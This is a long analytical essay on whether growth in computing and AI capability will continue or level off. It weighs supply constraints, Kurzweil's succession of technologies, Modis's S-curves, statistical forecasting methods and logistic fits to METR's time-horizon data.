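The Decoder reported the two supply ranges, and the later range for the largest runs comes from Epoch AI. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* gives the supercomputer figure, along with a need for 2 million chips and a cost of $200 billion. Epoch AI thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, and that power was more likely to be the constraint. A 9 GW machine would need almost twice as much power as Epoch AI expected any one location to supply, so developers would have to spread training over several sites.

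TSMC now sends its own staff to check the construction and power supply of US data centres, and said in October 2026 that the results were good. This is some evidence against an immediate power shortage, but it comes from a supplier that wants to sell chips.

The largest training runs also can't grow faster than the total stock of chips for long, even with unlimited electricity. If the largest run uses 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and such runs grow fourfold a year while total capacity grows 2.6-fold, the share reaches 28 percent after four years.

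### Packaging and raw materials

Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory chips into one unit with very short connections, is already in short supply. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit its customers' growth. He welcomed a rival's packaging technology because more capacity elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

Stacked memory, the other component that Epoch AI expected to limit chip production, is hard to make in quantity because one faulty layer ruins the whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 98 percent chance of working after assembly, only 78 percent of the stacks would work. Such a shortage raises prices and delays deliveries, but new factories and better methods can end it. TSMC is spending 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 budget on packaging, testing and related work.

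Raw materials could impose a harder limit if supplies ran out, but the usual examples involve concentrated supply more than depletion. Manufacturers grow silicon crystals in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of which comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Production there stopped after Hurricane Helene in September 2024 and resumed within weeks. Chip factories cool wafers and flush out equipment with helium, a by-product of natural gas that comes mostly from the United States and Qatar. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium and began restricting exports in 2023. Gallium goes mainly into radio chips, power electronics and LEDs, so a shortage would affect the equipment around AI processors more than the silicon transistors inside them.

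Chipmakers can usually outbid other buyers for materials they need in small amounts. Suppose a material adds $30 to the cost of a $30,000 wafer. If its price rose tenfold, the wafer would cost less than 1 percent more. Julian Simon's argument applies well in this case, because the high price would encourage recycling and new production without discouraging chip sales. It applies less well to a sudden interruption. If nobody has helium to sell for a few months, a factory that has run out can't get more at any price, so stockpiles and alternative suppliers matter more than the size of the world's reserves.

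### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Money is the most general limit on total computing, because the chips, the power and the factories all have to be paid for. Epoch AI's figures imply that spending on AI chips grew about 2.7-fold a year from early 2023 to late 2025. By the end of that period, it had reached an annual rate of $240 billion, about 0.2 percent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion.

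If spending grows at the yearly rate g and the economy at the rate w, the time until spending reaches a given share is

years = ln(target share / current share) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + w))

The table uses 3 percent growth for the economy and counts from the end of 2025.

| Growth of spending on AI chips | Years to 1% of the economy | Years to 5% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold a year, as in 2023–2025 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
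| Doubling every year | 2.4 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| 50% a year | 4.3 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 20% a year | 11 | 21 | 41 |

The world spends about 2.5 percent of its output on its armed forces and about a quarter on all investment, including housing and roads, so spending 5 percent on AI chips alone, before buildings and power, would be extraordinary. At the recent pace, chip spending would reach that share in early 2029. AI could make a larger share affordable by speeding up economic growth, but even growth of 10 percent a year would delay reaching 5 percent by only about three months.

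The limit implied by Rock's law is much less urgent. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020, when the world economy produced about $85 trillion a year. If factory costs double every four years and the world economy doubles every 25, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output around 2080.

Suppliers are planning for slower growth than in 2023–2025. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI chips would grow at a mid-to-high-50s percent annual rate for five years. In July, Wei called the outlook stronger than that but gave no new number. Analysts expect TSMC to invest $75–90 billion in 2027, an increase of roughly 20 to 45 percent. At 50 percent annual growth, AI chips would account for about 1 percent of the world economy in 2030, a large but possible share. *AI in 2030* also concludes that investment can continue on trend until then, and lists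 a change in investor sentiment among the main risks.

Total computing would keep growing even if spending on it grew no faster than the economy. If spending grew by 3 percent a year and the computing bought per dollar kept growing at its recent 49 percent, the computing sold each year would grow by 53 percent and double every 1.6 years. If computing per dollar also stopped improving, the amount sold would grow only as fast as the economy, at 3 percent a year, and double every 23 years.

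## The case that growth continues as technologies replace each other

Today's chips can't improve forever, so the optimistic case depends on what comes after them. Its supporters argue that computing has changed its underlying technology several times without slowing down. They also argue on statistical grounds, without a theory of causes, that technologies that have improved steadily have usually continued to do so.

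### Kurzweil's five technologies

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers built throughout the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn. The electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census used electrically driven dials to count. Relay computers used electromagnets to open and close metal contacts. Vacuum tubes switched currents without moving parts, and transistors did the same in a solid material. Integrated circuits, the only one of the five technologies that Moore's law describes, put many transistors on one chip.

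Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. Manufacturers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum in smaller ones, and then transistors took over. In *One Half an Argument*, he argues that the pressure to find a replacement grows as a limit comes into view. The combined curve therefore never levelled off, and even bent upwards as the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001.

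Kurzweil explains this acceleration with a short model. Let V be computing speed per dollar, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on them. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing that the spending buys:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

With constant spending, knowledge and speed both grow exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, as N = e^(nt), the solution is

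W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially. Kurzweil's printed solution is slightly wrong, because its logarithm rises only with the square of time, but the curve in the essay's chart is a double exponential.

Recent data contradict the acceleration. Kurzweil's curve implies a doubling time of about 11 months in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates 1.7 years for AI chips between 2023 and 2025, even though spending on them rose steeply. The error is probably in the assumption about knowledge. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of transistor counts takes more researchers than the last, which a model without rising difficulty can't reproduce. Growth could still continue at a steady rate, which is all most hardware forecasts assume.

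### The answer to Malthus

Kurzweil calls the objection that exponential trends run out of resources "the criticism from Malthus". Kurzweil replies that technology draws on resources much harder to exhaust than food or space. Engineers use today's computers to design the next generation, so the tools improve along with the product. Human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new designs to try. Matter and energy set a limit, but each calculation needs very little of either, and the amount keeps falling. Kurzweil therefore expected computing to stay below this limit throughout the century.

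Kurzweil, in reply to Modis, thought a trillions-fold improvement in price-performance was still possible. A trillion-fold improvement is only 40 doublings. Starting in 2012, these would take until about 2052 at one doubling a year, or until 2080 at one every 1.7 years. A ceiling a thousand times higher would add only ten more doublings.

The argument that new technologies keep growth going is also stronger for price-performance than for the total amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, AI's power needs are roughly doubling each year even as its chips become more efficient, so greater efficiency raises the limit on total computing but doesn't remove it.

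### A model of succession

For succession to sustain exponential growth, the replacements must be good enough and must arrive on time. Suppose that each technology follows a logistic curve, that its ceiling is ten times its predecessor's, and that the curves are T years apart. The envelope, which traces the best technology available at each moment, then rises tenfold every T years. Since 10 is about 2^3.32,

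doubling time = T / 3.32

A new technology every 6.6 years gives the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Small changes to the assumptions alter the outcome considerably.

| Ceiling of each new technology | Time between technologies | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the last | 6.6 years | Doubles every 2 years |
| 10 times the last | 10 years | Doubles every 3 years |
| 3 times the last | 6.6 years | Doubles every 4.2 years |
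| 10 times the last | Each interval 20 percent longer than the one before | Grows ever more slowly, without a ceiling |
| No successor | – | Levels off at the last ceiling |

Each technology has to grow faster than the envelope, or it would never overtake its predecessor. If each begins with a growth rate of a = 1, doubling about every eight months, the successor overtakes the old technology 4.4 years after the old one's midpoint. By then the old technology is at 99 percent of its ceiling and improving by about 1 percent a year. The envelope therefore rises in steps, much like the pulses that Burg and Ausubel found in chip density, and looks straight only over long periods.

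In this model, the old technology is still the best one available until the expected takeover, so the envelope up to then is the same whether or not a replacement is coming. If none comes, computing is at a tenth of its expected level 6.6 years after the expected takeover, and at a hundredth after another 6.6 years. Prototypes are more informative than the trend, because two years before its takeover, a successor in the model already performs about a sixth as well as the technology it will replace.

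The airspeed record shows that a succession of technologies can end even if another successor is physically possible. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of technology behind the record, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. The last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and there was too little economic or political will to develop a better one.

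The history of computing is also less regular than the model. Relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits all came into use within about 25 years, between 1940 and the mid-1960s, and integrated circuits have now been in use for about 60 years. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but almost all processors in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits. Most of the growth since the 1960s has therefore come from changes within just one of Kurzweil's five technologies, such as new transistor shapes and new ways of printing patterns.

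### Chips, systems and users

A better chip is useful only if the rest of the computer can keep it busy and people want to buy it. So when one technology replaces another, growth continues only if whole systems and their users make the change too.

When clock speeds levelled off, manufacturers adopted parallel chips, which helped only with programs that could divide their work. If 10 percent of a calculation has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. Programmers turned to problems with large amounts of data, such as web search and training neural networks, where every processor can do the same work on a different portion. The limit still holds for the original calculation, but it hardly applies to these.

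Continued growth also requires new buyers. Chipmakers have paid for increasingly expensive factories by moving from one group of buyers to another, most recently from phone makers to AI companies. If the next group were slow to appear, technical progress could be interrupted even if engineers had a successor technology ready.

Companies can also misjudge when a technology is finished. In a 1992 study of disk drives, the business scholar Clayton Christensen found that components improved along S-curves that flattened at different levels in different companies. Some firms got far more out of an old type of component than rivals who had given up on it, and firms that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones. A curve can flatten because managers expect it to and move their engineers elsewhere, so a slowdown at one company is poor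 evidence that a technology has reached its physical limit.

### S-curves inside a larger S-curve

Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, but argues that together they form a larger S-curve. Scientists discovered the stable chemical elements in four waves over three centuries, and railways spread across Italy in three waves. In both cases the total also followed an S-curve. Modis also expects slow growth between the waves, while people and industries reorganise. When the waves follow one another regularly, these lulls last about as long as the periods of fast growth.

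Modis uses this idea to measure how close the envelope is to its ceiling. The component curves are longest near the middle of the envelope and shorter towards both ends. When generations have shortened to 41 percent of the length of the longest one, the envelope has reached 80 percent of its ceiling. At 30 percent, it has reached 87 percent. Modis suggests that even a worker loading a computer maker's boxes onto lorries could use this rule. If the names on the boxes changed three times as often as they used to, the technology would be about 87 percent exhausted.

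Kurzweil replied that this nesting is irrelevant, because computing has already passed through several technologies and kept growing. But Italy's railways had also kept growing through several technologies before their last wave. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets an outer limit, so he and his critic disagree about how high that limit is.

Modis's rule can't settle this because it is symmetrical. A generation 41 percent as long as the longest fits an envelope at either 20 or 80 percent of its ceiling. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the longest generation has passed. Modis assumed it had for Microsoft's Windows, with Windows XP as the longest-lived version, and concluded that the technology would be 69 to 80 percent exhausted by 2012. But Windows 10, released in 2015, remained the newest version for more than six years, about a year longer than XP.

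Kurzweil also believes that the intervals between major technologies are shrinking, but he treats this as evidence of acceleration. Shorter generations therefore don't favour either forecast without an independent reason to think the ceiling is near or far.

Any envelope could also be one step of a larger curve, so the nesting has no obvious last level. Modis's own fits to world population illustrate this. Data from 1900 to 2009 follow an S-curve that had clearly departed from exponential growth by the 1980s. A fit to data at 50-year intervals from the time of Christ to 2000 gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent. Modis thinks further S-curves may follow the twentieth-century one. By the same reasoning, further S-curves could follow a plateau in computing.

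### Milestones chosen after the fact

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a different objection in *Postscript Re* (2000), asking whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the desired curves. A pessimist could likewise make space exploration appear to be ending by plotting Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s. Lanier also imagined dinosaurs extrapolating their growth in size until their descendants could touch the Moon. He accepted that exponential processes are real, but saw them as local and bounded. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's 2005 book, which has many rising charts but leaves out technologies that broke the pattern.

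Kurzweil answered that adding more machines makes the trend clearer, and asked whether any calculator from about 1901 had better price-performance than a device from 2001. This defends his choice of machines well, but it doesn't justify choosing computing over, say, aircraft. It also doesn't show that the growth was exponential, since a much slower rise would also make new machines better than old ones. Kurzweil explained the plateau in transport by saying that communication now meets many of the needs that once required travel. That may be true, but one can explain away almost any exception like this after it has happened.

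The number of past replacements depends on what counts as a separate technology. Computing has had four successful replacements if only the five technologies on Kurzweil's list count, and many more if each new transistor shape counts. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another success after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successes, the chance is 5/6 that the next replacement succeeds and 5/8 that the next three all do. These estimates are too high if people study computing because its replacements succeeded. A fairer test would include technologies regardless of how they turned out.

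### Extrapolation tested on many technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They gathered all the cost and production records they could find that covered at least ten consecutive years, which gave them up to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They then tested six formulas by fitting each one to the data before a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed.

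The two most successful formulas were a general form of Moore's law and a law that the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft:

Moore: cost = B·e^(−mt)
Wright: cost = B·x^(−w)

In Moore's law, cost falls with time alone, while in Wright's law it falls with experience, measured as the total number of units ever produced. Wright's law forecast costs slightly better. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

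Moore's law and Wright's law perform almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially, as x = A·e^(gt). Solving this for t and substituting it into Moore's law gives a cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

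Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Under Moore's law, cost would keep falling at the same yearly rate. Under Wright's law, the fall would slow, because with constant yearly output each doubling of total production takes twice as long as the last. If Wright's law holds, a lasting slump in chip sales would slow the improvement of chips as well as the growth of computing. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases in which production stopped growing to tell which law would hold.

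Forecasting errors grew with the horizon. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose in a straight line at about 2.5 percent a year. Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, within a factor of about two, and 2 cents in 2030, within a factor of about five.

### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, improved on this method by treating progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

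y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. The forecast extends the average change over the last m years from the latest cost. Fitting a line to the whole record implies that costs will return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the setback is permanent and later progress starts from the new level.

For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

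K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. With five years of changes, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the bracket, so it grows about ninefold.

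Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this correlation removed the discrepancy. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

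The next table applies the corrected formula to the cost of a transistor, which fell by 39 percent a year over the 38 years of data.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 6- to 26-fold |
| 10 | 150-fold | 47- to 470-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3,600- to 130,000-fold |

The range widens quickly, but even its lower end is a large improvement. That now looks overconfident. Bajarin estimates that the cost of manufacturing a transistor on a leading AI chip has recently risen. This isn't the same series as Farmer and Lafond's, but under their formula the chance of five years without any fall in cost would have been only about one in a thousand. Their data do contain sudden changes of trend, which count towards the average error across technologies, but that average can still be a poor guide to one technology that is approaching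 a limit.

The selection of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and excluded 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear power. This rule could have excluded technologies that improved for a while and then got worse, which would make trends seem more durable than they are. Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out various data sets made little difference. The larger limitation is that many records cover only 15 or 20 years, so the tests provide good evidence about the next decade but very little about the next fifty years.

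### How long an unexplained trend should last

Someone with no usable model of a trend can still use its age to guess roughly how much longer it will last. In the Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids, published in May 2026, Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. For example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to erupt within the next hour, but one that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to.

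The calculation assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted t years will end within another s years only if this fraction is greater than t/(t + s), so

chance of ending within s years = 1 − t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under Lindy's law, the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent, and there is an even chance that it lasts at least another seven years. "On average" in Lindy's law has to mean this median, because the mean of the distribution is infinite.

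The distribution is Pareto with an exponent of 1, and Alexander admits to not knowing what that assumption means for AI. With an exponent of 2, the chance would be 40 percent, and with 0.5 it would be 12 percent. Even with the original exponent, the estimate is very imprecise, because the 95 percent range for the remaining life of a seven-year trend runs from about two months to 273 years.

The answer also depends on which trend one chooses and when it began.

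| Trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress, from 2019 | 7 years | 59% |
| Speed of data-centre GPUs, from 2007 | 19 years | 34% |
| Components per chip, from 1959 | 67 years | 13% |
| Computing speed per dollar, from 1890 | 136 years | 7% |

All four describe the growth of computing or of AI, which depends on computing. Whether a trend has ended also depends on what counts as an ending. Moore's law ended in the 1970s if it meant a doubling every year, but it survived that slowdown if it means any steady exponential growth.

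The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask how long a trend will last when they have reason to think it may be about to change. The rule implies that a trend becomes more likely to continue as it ages. This is reasonable if age is evidence of some hidden strength, but wrong for a process that uses up a finite stock. A 90-year-old is unlikely to live another 90 years, and the gains Moore attributed to circuit cleverness came closer to running out the longer they continued.

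Alexander defends the rule mainly against people who predict, without a model, that a trend will soon level off. He cites official forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly expected deployment to level off while it kept growing, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilise. These examples show that forecasters can expect a trend to level off too early, but Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

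Alexander prefers to use a model of the process where one exists, and engineers have one for chips. The duration rule gives even odds that the number of components per chip will keep growing for another 67 years, while Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that conventional chips have about two decades of efficiency gains left. If that estimate is roughly right, something would have to replace conventional chips for efficiency to keep improving for 67 years.

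## Can a ceiling be estimated before a curve bends?

A logistic curve has three unknowns: its ceiling M, its initial growth rate a and the date of its midpoint t0. Early data can determine only two quantities, the current level and the current growth rate. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost the same as the exponential

X = M·e^(a(t − t0))

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is approximately exponential, and doubling its ceiling M while moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that exponential unchanged. Early data therefore fit many logistic curves equally well and set no upper limit on the ceiling.

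### How little early data reveal

Suppose a quantity started out doubling every two years and has now reached 10 percent of its ceiling. Perfect measurements every two years over the past twenty years give 11 data points. The best-fitting exponential doubles every 2.02 years and is within 5 percent of every point. The table repeats the calculation for higher ceilings, with ceilings and future levels given as multiples of today's level.

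| Ceiling | Largest gap between the data and the best exponential | Level in 10 years | Level in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 24 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 31 | 510 |
| None | 0% | 32 | 1,024 |

The first and last rows differ by less than 5 percent over twenty years of history and by a factor of 100 over the next twenty. Modis's calculation gave a larger gap, 11 percent, at a tenth of the ceiling, because it compared the logistic curve with an exponential whose growth rate was already known. A forecaster has to estimate that rate from the same data, and fitting a slightly slower exponential removes more than half of the gap.

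Measurement errors of about 3 percent per point would hide the rest. With errors of 10 percent, the bend would become statistically detectable only after the quantity had passed about a quarter of its ceiling. At that point fewer than two doublings remain, and the quantity will reach 90 percent of its ceiling in about nine years. With errors of 20 percent, detecting the bend at a tenth of the ceiling would take several hundred independent measurements. Real hardware data are noisier than this, because chips arrive in generations and density can jump severalfold from one to the next.

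In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data with known ceilings. Their rule of thumb is that the fitted ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent.

The ceiling is much more uncertain when the data cover less of the curve. In the 2012 chapter, Modis used these simulations to put a 75 percent uncertainty on the fit to world population since the time of Christ. The population had supposedly reached 23 percent of its ceiling, so the ceiling could have been anywhere from 1.1 to 7.6 times the current population. But the chapter's numbers are inconsistent, because the 6 billion people alive in 2000 were 0.3 percent of the fitted ceiling of 1.75 trillion, not 23 percent.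 At 0.3 percent, the uncertainty would be far more than 75 percent.

The simulated data behind the favourable rule came from true logistic curves with fixed ceilings, so the 20 percent doesn't include the chance that the ceiling moves or that the process isn't logistic.

### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States

The US population shows how much that condition matters. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, who had rediscovered Verhulst's equation, fitted it to the US census in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States since 1790 and Its Mathematical Representation*. They chose the curve that passes through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910. It had a ceiling of 197 million people and a midpoint in 1914.

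| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 2000 | 185 | 281 |
| 2020 | 190 | 331 |

The curve was accurate to within 4 percent for forty years after the last count used to fit it. Anyone who tested it in 1950 would have judged it an excellent forecast. The population passed the supposed ceiling in the late 1960s and was 68 percent above it by 2020.

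Pearl and Reed had good data covering almost half of their curve, close to what Debecker and Modis's rule requires. Their estimate failed because birth rates, death rates and immigration later changed, and no one could have predicted these changes from the earlier counts. A visible bend in a curve is therefore better evidence of a slowdown than of the level at which growth will stop.

### How Modis's predictions turned out

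Modis's 2012 chapter made enough specific predictions to score. The outcomes below come from manufacturers' figures and official statistics.

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | Less than 8-fold growth left | About 30-fold growth by 2023 |
| US crude oil | Total production since 1859 levels off | Yearly production more than doubled between 2011 and 2024 |
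| Internet users outside the US and EU | 33 percent of people within ten years | About 60 percent in 2022 |
| Internet users in the US and EU | Ceilings of 72 percent and little more than 67 percent | Both above 90 percent |
| US GDP, adjusted for inflation | Growth rate falls progressively from 2013 | Growth averaged about 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, up from 1.9 percent in the previous eleven years |

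The transistor prediction missed by the most. Modis's chart marks Intel's Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors, as evidence for the S-curve and against the exponential. The chart's linear scale ends at 10 billion. The text allows for more, up to eight times Poulson's count, or about 25 billion. Amazon's Graviton2 server processor exceeded that in 2019, with about 30 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, although it includes a large graphics processor. From Poulson to the M3 Max, the count doubled about every 2.2 years, only slightly slower than its historical pace.

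Yearly US oil production figures are enough to reject the logistic curve. If cumulative production follows a logistic curve and has passed its midpoint, each year must add less than the one before. US production fell for most of the period between 1970 and 2008. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to extract oil from rock that earlier wells couldn't exploit, and yearly production passed its 1970 peak in 2018. The fitted ceiling was an estimate of the oil that older methods could reach.

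The internet forecast failed even though internet use obviously can't exceed 100 percent of people. That limit would have been a better guide than the fitted ceilings. Modis did expect a second wave of growth, but only after about a decade of slow growth that didn't occur.

US economic growth is a weaker test. An economy's growth rate falls by only a few hundredths of a percentage point a year near the midpoint of a logistic curve, while recessions and recoveries move it by several points. The data don't show the progressive decline that Modis predicted, but a decline that small would be hard to detect among those swings.

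One older forecast was much more accurate. Using data up to 1988, when many people expected AIDS deaths to keep growing exponentially, Modis predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all US deaths. The share peaked at slightly more than 2 percent in about 1995. AIDS caused roughly 1 percent of deaths in 1988, so the epidemic was already about two fifths of the way up and the curve had begun to bend. Effective drugs then cut deaths sharply, so we can't know whether the plateau would have lasted.

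Modis attributes the peak to society's unconscious ability to regulate threats, but the chapter doesn't test this explanation against ordinary ones such as safer behaviour. The same idea also makes failed forecasts hard to recognise. If a departure from the curve is interpreted as pressure to return to it, no data could refute the theory. For example, a chart of energy sources first drawn in the 1980s predicted that natural gas would replace oil while coal declined. Coal use held up instead, and Modis describes the widening gap as "a source of pressure to the system".

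### Six ceilings in Intel's chips

A better statistical method doesn't remove the difficulty of estimating a ceiling early. When Burg and Ausubel compared growth models for Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013, a model with two logistic curves scored 14 points better than an exponential, even after a penalty for extra constants, and a model with six scored better still. By the usual interpretation, a 14-point difference means the data support two logistics about 1,100 times as strongly as the exponential. This probably overstates the evidence, because successive chips share designs and factories and so aren't independent.

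Burg and Ausubel's logistic curves must describe transistor density rather than its logarithm, although the paper doesn't make this obvious. The equation is for density, but they took logarithms of the data before fitting and list the ceilings in logarithmic units. The higher of the two ceilings is 7.0, or 10⁷ transistors per square millimetre, and its curve has a midpoint in 2008. In that year the curve should be near 5 million if it describes density, or near 170,000 if it describes the logarithm. Intel's dual-core 45 nm chips of 2008 had about 4 million, which is much closer to the value for density. The only effect of taking logarithms was to give early and late chips equal weight in the fit.

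There also seems to be a misprint in the results for the six-curve model. The last ceiling appears as 9.95, but its confidence interval is 6.9 to 7.0. The intended figure was probably 6.95. The difference matters because 9.95 would put the ceiling a thousand times higher. With that correction, the six ceilings are:

| Midpoint of the wave | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Increase over the previous ceiling |
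|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 18 | – |
| 1972 | 350 | 19-fold |
| 1980 | 2,800 | 8-fold |
| 1991 | 31,000 | 11-fold |
| 1999 | 680,000 | 22-fold |
| 2008 | 9 million | 13-fold |

Chips passed the first five of these ceilings within the period the data cover, and the sixth almost immediately afterwards. Intel's Broadwell chips, which began shipping in 2014, fitted 1.3 billion transistors into 82 square millimetres, or about 16 million per square millimetre. Expensive smartphone processors reached about 100 million per square millimetre in 2020, and Apple's A17 Pro reached about 180 million in 2023.

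This doesn't refute Burg and Ausubel, who expected one or two more pulses before a final plateau. One tenfold pulse would bring density to roughly 100 million transistors per square millimetre and a second to roughly a billion, so current chips could be in the second. But the score that favours six logistics measures only how well they describe past data, and the fit can't include a seventh until chips have started to follow it.

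Their data also come only from Intel after the early years. Intel had serious trouble moving beyond its 14 nm process in the late 2010s, while TSMC kept advancing. A plateau in Intel's chips could therefore reflect the company's difficulties rather than a limit on silicon.

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis questioned whether single technologies follow S-curves. They tracked 14 technologies used in computer memory, monitors, printers and data transmission. Performance usually rose in irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement and then sudden jumps, and seldom followed a single smooth S. If that pattern is general, a logistic curve fitted during a flat period will put the ceiling just above the current level, and the fit will look excellent until the next jump.

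### A logistic curve for AI capabilities

The most prominent recent attempt concerns the abilities of AI models, but the statistical problem is the same as for chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

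Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was in June 2025. METR's estimates around that date were about 1.5 hours for a model released in April and 1.8 hours for one released in July. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so the fitted ceiling must have been about 3.5 hours.

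The fitting method largely explains this result. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon, while METR minimises the squared error in its logarithm. On the linear scale, estimating a 160-minute horizon 10 percent too low gives an error of 16 minutes, which adds 256 to the total squared error. Estimating a 3-second horizon ten times too high gives an error of 27 seconds, or 0.45 minutes, which adds only 0.2. The first error therefore counts more than a thousand times as much as the second, although it matters far less for judging a growth trend.

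The early models therefore had almost no influence, and the curve had to fit mainly those released in 2025. Over only seven months, exponential growth is hard to distinguish from a straight line. The middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight, so the fit put the middle in that period. The same models fit the exponential quite well on a logarithmic scale. Starting from about 92 minutes in April 2025, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 185 minutes in November, and METR's estimate was 162. A METR researcher wrote in late 2025 that the error bars on individual horizons had usually been a factor of about two in each direction, so a shortfall of 13 percent is well within the error.

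Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different fitting criteria make the comparison with METR unfair. Their logistic curve had a squared error of 27 on the linear scale, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But a more flexible exponential, which they had fitted to AI models' success on each task, had an error of 2,875. It did worse than the simpler exponential because it was fitted to a different target, so these scores can't show which growth law is true.

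Their second model multiplies together one S-curve for each technology, which makes a slowdown unavoidable. Each technology adds roughly the same amount to the overall percentage growth rate before its midpoint and almost nothing afterwards, so the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that haven't yet reached their midpoints. With a fixed list of technologies, growth slows in steps and then stops. Ge and colleagues included two, and estimated that the second, training in step-by-step reasoning, would pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026. Their conclusion that progress will plateau without a breakthrough follows from ending the list there.

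*Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, changes the original title from a question to a statement, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". However, its abstract still gives the aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are.

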